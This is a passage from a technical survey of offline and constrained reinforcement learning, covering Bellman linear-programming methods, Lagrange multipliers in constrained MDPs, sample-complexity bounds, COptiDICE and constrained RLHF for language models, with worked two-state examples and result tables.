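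ALBUM's simpler design also saves computation, with half as many parameters as FQL and 44% less time per step. Yang and colleagues also put ALBUM's value networks into IFQL, a method that picks actions from a flow model. Without further tuning, IFQL's success rate rose from 30.4% to 68.8% on the scene tasks and from 19.0% to 72.3% on the 3×3 puzzles.

Two details make the average look somewhat better than it is. Yang and colleagues chose the loss coefficients using their ablation tasks, and the three tasks in the table above come from environments where ALBUM beat every method in the main comparison. In a second comparison, which included methods that plan several actions at once, ALBUM averaged 37.5%, below FQL and three of those methods.

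### Learning the multipliers

A hinge gives every violated row the same weight, however large the violation. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, published in November 2026, keep the program and replace the fixed coefficients with learned multipliers. A row with violation y (negative if the constraint has slack) gets the weight

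[μ + ρy]₊

After each network update, the multiplier μ moves towards the average of this weight. The parameter ρ sets both how fast μ changes and how strongly a row's weight depends on its violation. With μ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, a violation of 1 gets a weight of 0.15 and a violation of 100 gets 10.05. The exact method has one μ per row, but the neural version, AL-LBLP, has only three in total.

When training converges, the weights satisfy ALBUM's coefficient condition as an equality. Their average, with the weight on each one-step Bellman row multiplied by 1−γ, equals ω_Q + ω_V. This gives a convenient check on a run. The target was 0.15, and the measured values in the ten environments were between 0.148 and 0.154.

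The method trains Q and V without using the policy, so the same Q and V can be used with several kinds of policy. A Gaussian policy averaged 55.8% on the 50 tasks, and a flow policy averaged 55.7%. A third option, best-of-N, draws N actions from a flow model trained to imitate the logged actions and takes the one with the highest Q. It averaged 60.1%, compared with 60.3% for the strongest competitor, a flow method called FAC.

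| Environment | FQL | FAC | ALBUM | AL-LBLP, Gaussian | AL-LBLP, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 78.6 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 76.8 |
| Ant maze, giant | 8.6 | 23.0 | 28.1 | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 57.4 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 85.6 | 96.1 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 4.2 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 17.4 | 47.7 |
| Ant soccer | 60.2 | 67.7 | 36.1 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| One cube | 95.8 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
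| Two cubes | 28.6 | 33.1 | 13.3 | 16.4 | 20.2 |
| Scene | 55.8 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 29.6 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 85.8 | 96.1 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 17.2 | 32.3 | 20.6 | 17.3 | 21.0 |

AL-LBLP is strongest on long mazes. FAC is better on ball and object tasks, including all five manipulation environments. FAC also does best with image inputs, averaging 76.0% on five manipulation environments, compared with 65.4% for FQL and 64.7% for AL-LBLP with a Gaussian policy.

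### Long mazes and large batches

For the longest mazes, Park and colleagues raised K from 10 to 50 and γ from 0.995 to 0.999. With 4,096 samples per batch and ρ retuned for that size, the Gaussian policy succeeded in 81.5% of attempts on the giant humanoid maze and 79.8% on the giant ant maze. At the usual batch size of 256, it succeeded in 71.0% and 64.6%. ALBUM with the same K, γ and batch size succeeded in 1.2% and 29.5%.

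ALBUM fails on the segments that reach the goal, which make up fewer than 1% of the logged segments in these mazes and contain all the information about the goal's location. In those segments, ALBUM violated the K-step constraints on Q by an average of 586 in the humanoid maze and 357 in the ant maze, while AL-LBLP's average violation was less than 2 in both. On the first task in each maze, ALBUM's values stayed at their floor throughout. Its average violation over all segments was negative, so a user needs to check the segments with rare rewards separately to see the problem.

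AL-LBLP did not collapse at any batch size up to 8,192. When Park and colleagues increased only the batch size, the success rates of FQL and FAC both fell to zero at 4,096 on the giant ant maze and the large humanoid maze. FQL's drop was small, however, since its success rates there were only 8.6% and 4.2% to begin with.

Part of AL-LBLP's gain comes from a change to the policy's objective. The objective has two terms, one that favors actions with high Q and one that imitates the logged actions, and the right balance between them depends on the scale of Q. Park and colleagues divide the Q term by the average size of Q − V, which measures how much the choice of action matters. With the same value networks and one imitation weight for all environments, this gave an average success rate of 49.3%, compared with 29.5% when they divided by the average size of Q.

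Performance is sensitive to the choice of ρ. At ρ = 0.1, average success on ten tasks was 57.5% after a million steps but 43.9% after three million, and on one scene task it fell from 91.3% to 8.7%. At ρ = 1, the average rose from 47.6% to 58.0% over the same period. A small ρ speeds up learning but enforces the constraints loosely, so for long runs it is safer to use a larger ρ or to evaluate the policy regularly and save the best version.

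### Random transitions and independent evidence

The theory behind the K-step rows and the bounds on the solution assumes deterministic transitions. When outcomes are random, the hinge biases values towards the lucky ones, as the earlier log barrier does. Suppose the only logged action in a starting state earns a total of 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its value is 5. With ALBUM's coefficients, raising Q and V together by 1 adds 0.15 to the loss but removes 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 in one-step penalties, so minimising the loss pushes both up to 10. AL-LBLP has a milder form of this bias because its penalties grow with the violation. Its convergence theory covers tables and linear features with a multiplier for each row, but not the neural version, which has three multipliers.

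The same four researchers, at KAIST and NAVER Labs in South Korea, wrote both papers. Most of the scores for competing methods in the papers' main comparisons come from earlier publications. The researchers also tuned AL-LBLP's ρ and imitation weight for each environment on one of the five tasks that count towards its average. An independent test on tasks with random outcomes would be the most informative next experiment, because OGBench's largely deterministic simulations suit the method's assumptions.

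## Adding cost constraints

An agent often has to limit something besides its reward, such as a robot's energy use or a vehicle's risk of collision. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives each state-action pair one or more costs c_i(s,a) and limits the expected discounted total of each. The occupancy LP needs only one more row per cost:

maximise Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to the flow constraints, μ ≥ 0, and Σ μ(s,a) c_i(s,a) ≤ b_i for every i

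The budgets b_i use the same scale as the normalised return, so at γ = 0.9 a budget of 0.45 allows a discounted total cost of 4.5. Each new row has a dual variable λ_i ≥ 0, the price of that cost. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write out the dual. With costs and budgets it becomes

minimise (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) + Σ b_i λ_i

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), and λ ≥ 0

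For fixed prices, this is the value LP of an agent that pays λ_i for each unit of cost.

### The two-state example with a budget

Suppose staying in state 2 costs 1 per step, the other three actions cost nothing, and the budget is 0.45. The best unconstrained policy has a cost of 0.9, twice the budget. The earlier solution by hand gives

return = 1.8 − 0.8μ(1,stay) − 3.8μ(2,move)

cost = 0.9 − 0.9μ(1,stay) − 1.9μ(2,move)

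The cost must fall by 0.45. Staying longer in state 1 lowers the return by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 per unit of cost reduction, while moving back from state 2 lowers it by 3.8/1.9 = 2. The optimum therefore only increases the time spent staying in state 1, giving μ(1,stay) = 0.5, μ(1,move) = 0.05 and μ(2,stay) = 0.45. This is the earlier one-in-eleven policy, which stays in state 1 with probability 10/11 and has a return of 1.4.

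The shadow price is 8/9, so raising the budget by 0.01 raises the return by about 0.009. This rate holds for budgets between 0 and 0.9. Above 0.9, the constraint no longer binds and the shadow price is zero. The dual objective matches the optimal return. With a shadow price of 8/9, V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 11.11, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.45 × 8/9 = 1.4.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but this problem does not. The only deterministic policies within the budget are staying in state 1, which gives a return of 1, and moving back and forth, which gives a return of 0. In general, each budget constraint allows a vertex of the linear program to have one more positive occupancy, so with k budgets some optimal policy randomises in at most k states.

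The budget limits the average cost over many runs. A run that first moves at step t has a cost of 0.9 to the power t + 1, which exceeds 0.45 if the agent moves within its first seven steps. Under the optimal policy, this happens in 49% of runs. A user who needs every run to stay within a limit has to track the remaining budget as part of the state.

### Why a fixed price does not give the policy

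If the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the cost constraint is known, one shortcut is to subtract the multiplier times the cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP. The table shows the penalised return, which is the return minus the multiplier times the cost.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Penalised, price 0.8 | Penalised, price 8/9 | Penalised, price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
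| Move, then stay in state 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Move with probability 1/11, then stay in state 2 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.95 |

The agent moves at once if the multiplier on cost is below 8/9 and never moves if it is above 8/9. At exactly 8/9, the optimal policy for the constrained problem ties with both deterministic policies, so solving the penalised problem does not single it out. A greedy agent's cost jumps from 0.9 to 0 as the multiplier passes 8/9, and no multiplier makes it 0.45.

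Ding, Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut the "scalarization fallacy" in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023). Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show the problem in a simple monitoring task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing each available action with probability one half is optimal. However, when both multipliers equal 1, every location has the same reward, so every policy maximises the penalised return, including one that never visits the second region.

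### Zero duality gap and its limits

The best Lagrange multipliers still give the correct optimal return. For a finite CMDP, this follows from ordinary linear programming duality, and Altman's earlier work established it for more general problems. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for continuous states and actions when the rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. The result is not obvious when the problem is written in terms of the policy, because the return is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

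The proof first shows that the best return is a concave function of the budget. Given two budgets and an optimal policy for each, the average of the two policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, whose return and cost are the averages of the original two. The best return at the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, so the function is concave. It then has a supporting line at each budget, and the slope of that line is the dual variable for the cost constraint.

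In the example, the best return rises in a straight line from 1 at a budget of 0 to 1.8 at a budget of 0.9, then stays flat. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the best return is 1 for any budget below 0.9 and 1.8 from there on. This function is not concave, so the duality gap reappears. At the budget of 0.45, the dual bound is still 1.4, but the best deterministic policy earns 1.

A neural network can represent only some policies, so restricting the problem to those policies may also leave a duality gap. Paternain and colleagues show that this gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. If the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities add up to at most ε in every state, their occupancies differ by at most ε/(1−γ) in total. Suppose a network's policy moves from state 1 with probability 0.101 instead of 0.091. Then ε is 0.02 and, with γ =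 0.9, the bound is 0.2. The occupancies actually differ by 0.058, which raises the cost from the budgeted 0.45 to 0.476, about 6% over budget.

The theorem also does not provide a way to do the hardest step in finding the best dual variable, which is maximising the penalised return for each value tried. No method guarantees finding this maximum with a neural network.

### Strict feasibility and the size of the multiplier

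Most guarantees assume Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack. Let ζ be the largest slack any policy can achieve. In the example ζ is 0.45, because staying in state 1 has zero cost. For a single constraint, a user can check the condition by solving an ordinary MDP that minimises the cost alone.

The condition keeps the multiplier finite. At the optimal price, no policy has a higher penalised return than the optimal one, so a policy with slack ξ must satisfy

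its return + λ*ξ ≤ optimal return

So λ* is at most the difference in return divided by ξ. For the policy that stays in state 1, this bound is (1.4 − 1)/0.45 = 8/9, which is the exact value of λ*. The policy that moves back and forth has the same slack but a return of 0, so its bound is looser, at about 3.1.

If the budget were zero, the best return would be 1 and strong duality would still hold. But every multiplier of 8/9 or more would be optimal, so a learner could raise the multiplier forever without affecting the solution.

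Algorithms use such a bound to cap the multiplier. In the example, a cap of 0.5 is too low, so the agent always moves, the cost stays at 0.9, and the multiplier remains at its cap. The multiplier also remains at its cap if no policy can meet the budget, so a user should compute the minimum achievable cost before raising the cap.

### Adjusting the price during learning

Since the right price is unknown, a learner usually adjusts it after each round:

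λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost of the latest policy − budget))

Suppose the price starts at zero, η = 0.1, and the agent in the example always plays a greedy policy for the current price. It moves for the first 20 rounds, and each round raises the price by 0.045. The price is then 0.9, which is above 8/9, so the agent stays in state 1 and the price falls to 0.855. The agent then moves again, and the two policies alternate from then on.

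| Rounds | Average return | Average cost | Cost of latest policy | Sum of (cost − budget) | Sum of overspending only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 9 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1.408 | 0.459 | 0.9 | 9 | 229.5 |

The averages approach the optimum, even though no single policy does, because of how the multiplier is updated. Each overspend raises the multiplier by η times its size, so the multiplier is at least η times the total overspend so far. If the multiplier stays bounded, the average overspend shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

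The agent can correctly combine these rounds into one policy in two ways. It can draw one of the past policies at random at the start of each run and follow it throughout, or it can average the occupancies and extract a policy from the result. Here, the extracted policy tends to the optimal one, which moves with probability 1/11. Averaging the action probabilities instead would give roughly the earlier policy that moves with probability 1/2, whose cost is about 0.82.

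For long-run averages, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multipliers after training. They train one policy that receives the multipliers as part of its state. During use, the agent in the monitoring task might stay in region 1 until the multiplier for region 2 has risen enough to make it leave. With probability one, the resulting trajectory satisfies the constraints in the long run, and its reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee requires the updates to continue, because fixing the multipliers at any one set of values leaves a policy that may be far from optimal.

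### Violations that cancel

An average within budget is enough if the rounds take place in a simulator and only the final mixture matters, but not if each round is a real drive or treatment. Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that guarantees for earlier primal-dual algorithms used a measure of regret in which a safe episode could cancel an unsafe one. They call this measure weak regret and propose strong regret, which counts only positive reward shortfalls and constraint violations.

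In the last two columns of the table, the signed sum is still 9 after 1,000 rounds, but the overspending alone adds up to 229.5 and grows by 0.45 every second round. A run can therefore be unsafe even if its average cost converges to the budget, so users should plot the cost of each policy separately.

Müller and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps, where the reward conflicted with the constraint. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. Changing the learning rate affected how often it oscillated but not how widely. The two-state example behaves the same way, because the agent still chooses between costs of 0 and 0.9 at any learning rate.

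### Regularised and optimistic updates

Ding and colleagues give two methods whose latest policy converges. Writing J for the normalised return and C for the cost, their regularised method searches for the saddle point of

J(π) − λ(C(π) − b) + τ [ H(π) + ½λ² ]

where H(π) is the discounted entropy of the policy's actions. The policy maximises this function and λ minimises it. The entropy term favours random policies, so a slightly higher price changes the action probabilities slightly instead of flipping them, and the ½λ² term damps the price.

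The damping also introduces an error. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives C − b = τλ, so the regularised solution exceeds the cost limit whenever λ is positive. With τ = 0.05 and λ = 0.9, the excess is 0.045. A smaller τ reduces the excess but slows convergence. Ding and colleagues prove that the latest policy is within ε of optimal in both return and cost after on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 64.

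Their optimistic method avoids this error by using the previous gradient to predict the next one. The effect is easiest to see in occupancies. Let z be the weight on the policy that moves, with weight 1 − z on the one that stays in state 1. The Lagrangian is then

L = 1.4 − 0.9 (z − 0.5)(λ − 8/9)

Plain gradient steps circle the saddle point and move away from it, as they did for the flow constraints. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the saddle point grows by 0.4% a step. An optimistic step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, and the distance then shrinks by 0.4% a step. With a step size of 0.5, plain steps increase the distance by 10% a step and optimistic steps reduce it by 15%.

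Ding and colleagues prove that a version acting directly on the policy needs on the order of log²(1/ε) updates, with constants that depend on the problem. The theorem requires all optimal policies to share the same state-visit frequencies and every state to have a positive starting probability, so it does not cover the two-state example, which always starts in state 1. In their experiment, the standard method oscillated and its final policy violated the constraint. Both new methods ended within the budget, and the optimistic one earned slightly more reward. PID Lagrangian, which uses a controller-style update of the multiplier, also avoided oscillation but earned much less reward.

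Both theorems cover a single constraint and assume exact values. Müller and colleagues extended the regularised method to several constraints, with a bound of order 1/ε¹⁰, and then to an unknown model. Over K episodes, their strong regret grows at most as K^0.93. This was the first bound below linear growth for a primal-dual algorithm, but it is weak: under it, halving the average violation would take well over 10,000 times as many episodes. The algorithm did better in their experiments than the bound suggests, though they chose its parameters by trial rather than from the theorem. Programs over confidence sets, like the one in UCRL-LP, can include the budget as a row and achieve a strong regret of √K, but they require solving a large linear program repeatedly.

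### Tightened budgets and the number of samples

Because of estimation errors, a policy that meets the budget in the estimated model can exceed it in the real one. The usual remedy is to solve the problem with a smaller budget. In the example, planning for 0.43 instead of 0.45 leaves a margin of 0.02. The return lost is the margin times the shadow price, here 0.02 × 8/9 ≈ 0.018.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) applies such a margin in a method based on occupancies. Its proof bounds the sum of the multipliers by 2/φ, where φ measures the available slack. The usual bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is 1/φ, and it doubles here because the margin may use up to half the slack.

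Under both relaxed and strict feasibility, the policy may lose up to ε of return. Relaxed feasibility also allows it to exceed the budget by up to ε, while strict feasibility requires it to stay within the budget.

Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, compare allowing small budget violations with allowing none. Their framework repeatedly runs any solver for ordinary MDPs, estimates the resulting policy's cost, and updates the dual variable. Let f be the larger of the solver's error and the estimate's error. Loosening the budget by 2f gives a policy that loses at most 4f of discounted return and exceeds the true budget by at most 6f. Tightening the budget by 4f prevents any violation, but the loss can reach 16f divided by the normalised slack, or about 36f when the slack is 0.45.

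The table gives the number of samples for n states and m actions, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. In each row, ζ is the slack, measured on the same scale as the return in that row.

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted | nm/((1−γ)³ε²) | nm/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | Liu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Simulator, linear CMDP with d features | d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) | Liu and colleagues, 2025 |
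| Simulator, k constraints | knm/((1−γ)³ε²) | k³nm/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | Buckley and colleagues |
| Simulator, average reward | nm(B+h)/ε² | nm(B+h)/(ε²ζ²) | Wei and colleagues |
| Online, in episodes of H steps | nmH³/ε² | nmH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | Liu, Li and Yang, 2026 |

Sharan Vaswani and colleagues first proved the bounds in the top row in 2022, by estimating a model. The 2025 framework achieves the same bounds without estimating a model. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the model-based method to k constraints. The extended method queries every state-action pair equally often and outputs a policy drawn at random from all those it computed.

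*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) treats the undiscounted case. B bounds the time before a policy settles into the states it keeps revisiting, and h bounds how much the starting state can matter. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) measures sample complexity in episodes because its agent has no simulator.

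With discounting, if small violations are acceptable, the sample bound equals the best possible one for an ordinary MDP, so adding a constraint does not increase the worst-case number of samples. The same is true online. The bound does not depend on ζ because loosening the budget itself creates slack.

Strict feasibility requires more samples because the margin is multiplied by a dual variable that can be as large as one over the slack. To keep the loss below ε, the estimates must be more accurate by that factor, and the number of samples grows with its square. In every row, the strict bound is larger than the relaxed one by at least a factor of one over the square of the slack per step. For the two-state example with rewards halved and ε = 0.1, the relaxed bound is 400,000 samples and the strict bound is about 2 million. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.45, the strict bound would be 4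 billion.

Some of this extra sampling is unavoidable in the worst case. Wei and colleagues construct average-reward problems in which any algorithm's sample size must grow as 1/ζ². In the two-state example, however, the dual variable is 8/9 at any budget below 0.9, so tightening the budget lowers the reward by only 8/9 per unit of margin, even when the slack is small.

### Staying within budget while learning

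Strict feasibility applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns, so the policies it runs while learning online can still exceed the budget. Müller and colleagues note that some violation is inevitable without further knowledge, because an agent can learn that an unfamiliar action is unsafe only by trying it.

The agent can get that knowledge from a policy already known to be safe. Suppose the agent in the example knows that staying in state 1 costs nothing and that no action costs more than 1. It can put a weight of 0.45 on the policy that moves and 0.55 on the one that stays. Even if every step of the moving policy cost 1, the expected cost would be 0.45, so the agent stays within the budget while still collecting data on state 2. As it learns the true costs, it can raise the weight on the moving policy to one half.

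In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) turn this principle into an algorithm for several rewards at once. It combines optimistic estimates of rewards with pessimistic estimates of costs and updates the occupancies by mirror ascent. If the learner knows a policy that strictly satisfies the constraints, along with that policy's costs, then with high probability every policy it runs over T episodes stays within the budgets. The policy extracted from the averaged occupancies falls short of the best trade-off by an amount on the order of 1/√T. The guarantee still holds if the learner knows the safe policy but not its costs. If it doesn't know the policy either, the total violation stays below a constant however long it learns.

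These guarantees apply to limits on the expected cost of an episode or at a given step. For a self-driving car, the known safe policy could be a cautious rule-based controller.

### Changing the starting state

An ordinary MDP has one policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a CMDP generally does not. If the agent in the example starts in state 2 with the same budget of 0.45, the best policy leaves state 2 with probability 0.109 at each step and then stays in state 1 forever. It earns 1.395, and the dual variable on the cost constraint rises to 1.1. The best policy from state 1 instead leaves that state and stays in state 2, so starting it in state 2 would give a cost of 1, more than twice the budget.

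A user who changes the starting distribution therefore has to check the cost again and may have to solve the program again. Tercan and Ozay give bounds on the reward a new solution could achieve. The starting distribution appears only in the objective of the dual, so the old values and cost multipliers still satisfy the dual's constraints and give an upper bound. For a start in state 2, this bound is 0.1 × 11.11 + 0.45 × 8/9 = 1.51, compared with an optimum of 1.395.

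The paper's two alternatives also give lower bounds, but these were looser in its numerical tests. One analyses how the solution of a linear program shifts when its right-hand side changes. The other solves a separate CMDP for each starting state, which is impractical for large problems. If the old policy stays within the budget and earns nearly as much as the dual bound, the program does not need to be solved again. The same calculation works when the budget changes, with the change multiplied by the old dual variable.

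### Multipliers in language-model training

Language-model developers face a similar trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. They trained the language model to maximise the reward subject to a limit on the average cost, raising the multiplier when the average exceeded the limit and lowering it otherwise. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2%. The learned multiplier also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than fixed weights did. Because the limit applies to an average over prompts, it allows some harmful answers.

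In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models into one training signal. Each model's score stops tracking human ratings once it gets too high, so they constrained each score to its useful range and used the constraints' multipliers as the weights in the combination.

Such training usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, which removes the ties between policies that make a fixed multiplier fail. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a risky one with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe one with reward 0 and cost 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. Without the penalty, both answers are equally good when the multiplier λ is 1, and at any other value the best policy always picks the same answer. With a penalty weight of 1, the best probability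 of the risky answer is 1/(1 + exp(λ − 1)), which falls smoothly as λ rises. A cost budget of 0.3 then corresponds to one multiplier, about 1.85, and one policy.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this property in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* to compute the best multiplier first, by minimising a smooth convex function. They then train the language model once with that multiplier fixed, which avoids the extra computation and instability of adjusting both together. The calculation assumes that the model can represent the ideal answer probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, alternate between training the model and updating the multiplier. They bound the remaining error in terms of how closely the network can approximate every policy.

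## Meeting cost constraints from logged data alone

A learner with only logged data has to estimate its latest policy's cost from density ratios before adjusting the multiplier, whereas one with a simulator can run the policy and measure the cost. If the ratios are wrong, a constraint violation can go undetected until the policy runs.

Suppose a log contains the four pairs of the two-state example equally often, staying in state 2 costs 1 per step, and the budget is 0.45. A policy that moves from state 1 with probability 1/9 and then stays in state 2 has an occupancy of 0.5 on (2,stay), so the true ratio of occupancy to log frequency is 0.5/0.25 = 2.0. If the estimated ratio is 1.8, the estimated cost is 0.45, exactly on budget, while the true cost is 0.50. The policy whose true cost is 0.45 moves with probability 1/11, so a difference of two percentage points in one action probability puts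 the cost 11% over budget.

The same mistake lowers the estimated return by 0.1. That matters less, because reward estimates only need to rank policies correctly, while cost estimates must be accurate in absolute terms. The optimum usually lies exactly at the budget, so unbiased errors put about half of all solutions over it. Searching over many policies makes this worse by favouring those with underestimated costs.

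### COptiDICE

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, add budget constraints to the penalised program that OptiDICE solves. The dual becomes

minimise over V and λ ≥ 0: (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) + α Σ d^D(s,a) f₊*(δ_λ(s,a)/α) + Σ_i λ_i b_i

where δ_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

This is one convex problem in V and λ together, whereas a constrained actor-critic method trains a critic, a policy and a multiplier on three different objectives. The derivative with respect to λ_i is the budget minus the estimated cost E_D[w c_i], so gradient descent gives the usual multiplier update, except that the cost is estimated rather than measured.

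The penalty also removes the ties that make a fixed multiplier on the cost constraint fail in the plain program. With a χ² penalty and α = 0.2, the best multiplier in the example is 0.97. At that value, the only solution has ratios of 2, 0.2, 1.8 and 0, which give the correct one-in-eleven policy. Any α up to about 0.5 gives the same ratios.

Lee and colleagues found that limiting the estimated cost still led to frequent violations, so they limit an upper bound on it. They keep the ratios fixed and change the weights of the logged transitions to make the cost as high as possible. The new weights may differ from the log by a KL divergence of at most ε, and the flow constraints must hold under them. The bound is the solution of another minimisation, over a number τ > 0 and a function χ of the state:

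τ log E_D exp( [ w(s,a) (c(s,a) + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1−γ)χ(s₀) ] / τ ) + τε

Here τ is the multiplier of the KL limit, and χ contains the multipliers of the flow constraints.

In the example, with the correct ratios and ε = 0.01, the share of (2,stay) can rise from 0.25 to 0.285, and the bound is 0.51. The learner then has to choose a more cautious policy to bring the bound down to 0.45. The bound also stays above the true cost of 0.50 under the earlier mistake of using a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2.0 on (2,stay). The flow constraints then hold only if that pair gets more weight, and the bound comes to 0.54.

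However, the bound applies to the ratios, while the agent runs a policy network trained to imitate the reweighted log. If the ratios describe the one-in-eleven policy but the network learns to move with probability 1/9, the ratios still satisfy the flow constraints, so checking those constraints would not show the mismatch. At ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.47 but the network's cost is 0.50. CoinDICE, an earlier method for confidence intervals, also searches over the ratios and gives an asymptotically valid bound for a given policy. COptiDICE reuses the ratios it already has, which avoids a nested search but lacks that guarantee.

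### The COptiDICE experiments

Lee and colleagues first generated 10,000 random problems with 50 states, four actions and a budget of 0.1. The logs held between 10 and 2,000 trajectories from a policy with a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11. They set ε to 0.1 divided by the number of trajectories, so the bound tightened as the log grew.

When the logging policy was within budget, solving the linear program for a model estimated from a small log produced a policy that severely violated the budget and earned no more reward than the logging policy. COptiDICE without the upper bound had smaller violations and earned more reward. When the logging policy was over budget, staying close to the data meant repeating its violations, and only COptiDICE with the upper bound generally met the budget. On the smallest logs, it gave up some reward to do so.

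The second set of experiments used four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and making a walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each step that broke a safety rule had a cost of 1, and the limit on the average cost was 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.3 for the others. In the main datasets, 80% of the trajectories were safe. Plain imitation generally met the limit but got little reward. COptiDICE without the upper bound often exceeded the limit, while the full version violated it less and got much more reward than imitation. On the walker, lowering the share of safe trajectories to 50% and then 20% raised both the reward and the cost of every method.

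### Semi-gradients and cost estimates

Semi-gradient training produces weights that rank actions well but violate the flow constraints, so they can't be used to estimate costs. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that the weights equal π(a|s)/π_D(a|s). They measure how much more often the new policy takes an action in a given state, but not how often it reaches that state.

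In the example, the weight on (2,stay) is 2 for every policy that stays in state 2. The estimated cost is therefore 0.5 whatever the agent does in state 1. The true cost is zero if the agent never leaves state 1 and 0.9 if it moves at once. With a budget of 0.6, the multiplier would fall to zero and the true cost would be 0.9, 50% over budget.

The paper's algorithm, CORSDICE, keeps these weights for the policy and computes a second ratio, w(s), for the states. The product of the two must satisfy the flow constraints. For the agent that moves at once, w(1) = 0.2 and w(2) = 1.8, so the estimated cost is 0.25 × 1.8 × 2 = 0.9. As in policy evaluation, a convex penalty makes the search for w(s) easier without changing the answer. An auxiliary network reduces the bias from single samples, which here affects actions as well as next states.

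The next table shows the root-mean-square error in estimated returns for policies trained on three simulated robots.

| Estimate | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient weights alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the state ratio added | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

### Guarantees with full tables

Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove a lower bound on the number of logged transitions any algorithm needs in the worst case. For n states, k budgets and a coverage coefficient C, the bound is proportional to (n+k)C/((1−γ)ε²), with ε measured in normalised return. The factor n+k, which is capped at the number of state-action pairs, arises because each vertex of the linear program has at most n+k positive occupancies. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, going from one budget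 to 100 raises the bound by only about 10%.

Their algorithm, DPDL, runs stochastic mirror descent on the Lagrangian, using one logged transition per step. It caps each ratio at C and their sum at (n+k)C, which keeps rarely logged pairs from dominating the updates. It also plans for a slightly tighter budget so that, with high probability, the final policy meets the original one. Chen and colleagues prove that this guarantee is possible only if some policy meets the budgets with slack.

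### Linear features and general function classes

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) replaces the table with d features. The method searches over the average feature vectors that policies can produce, restricted to weighted sums of the logged feature vectors with weights between −C and C. Each logged next state can then stand in for the unknown transition probabilities. Gabbianelli and colleagues' method needed 1/ε⁴ transitions because its inner loop used fresh data at every step. Hong and Tewari reuse the whole log in every round, which reduces this to 1/ε².

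The learned policy may exceed each cost budget by up to ε. Tightening the budgets in advance removes the violation, but the logged data must then cover two policies instead of one.

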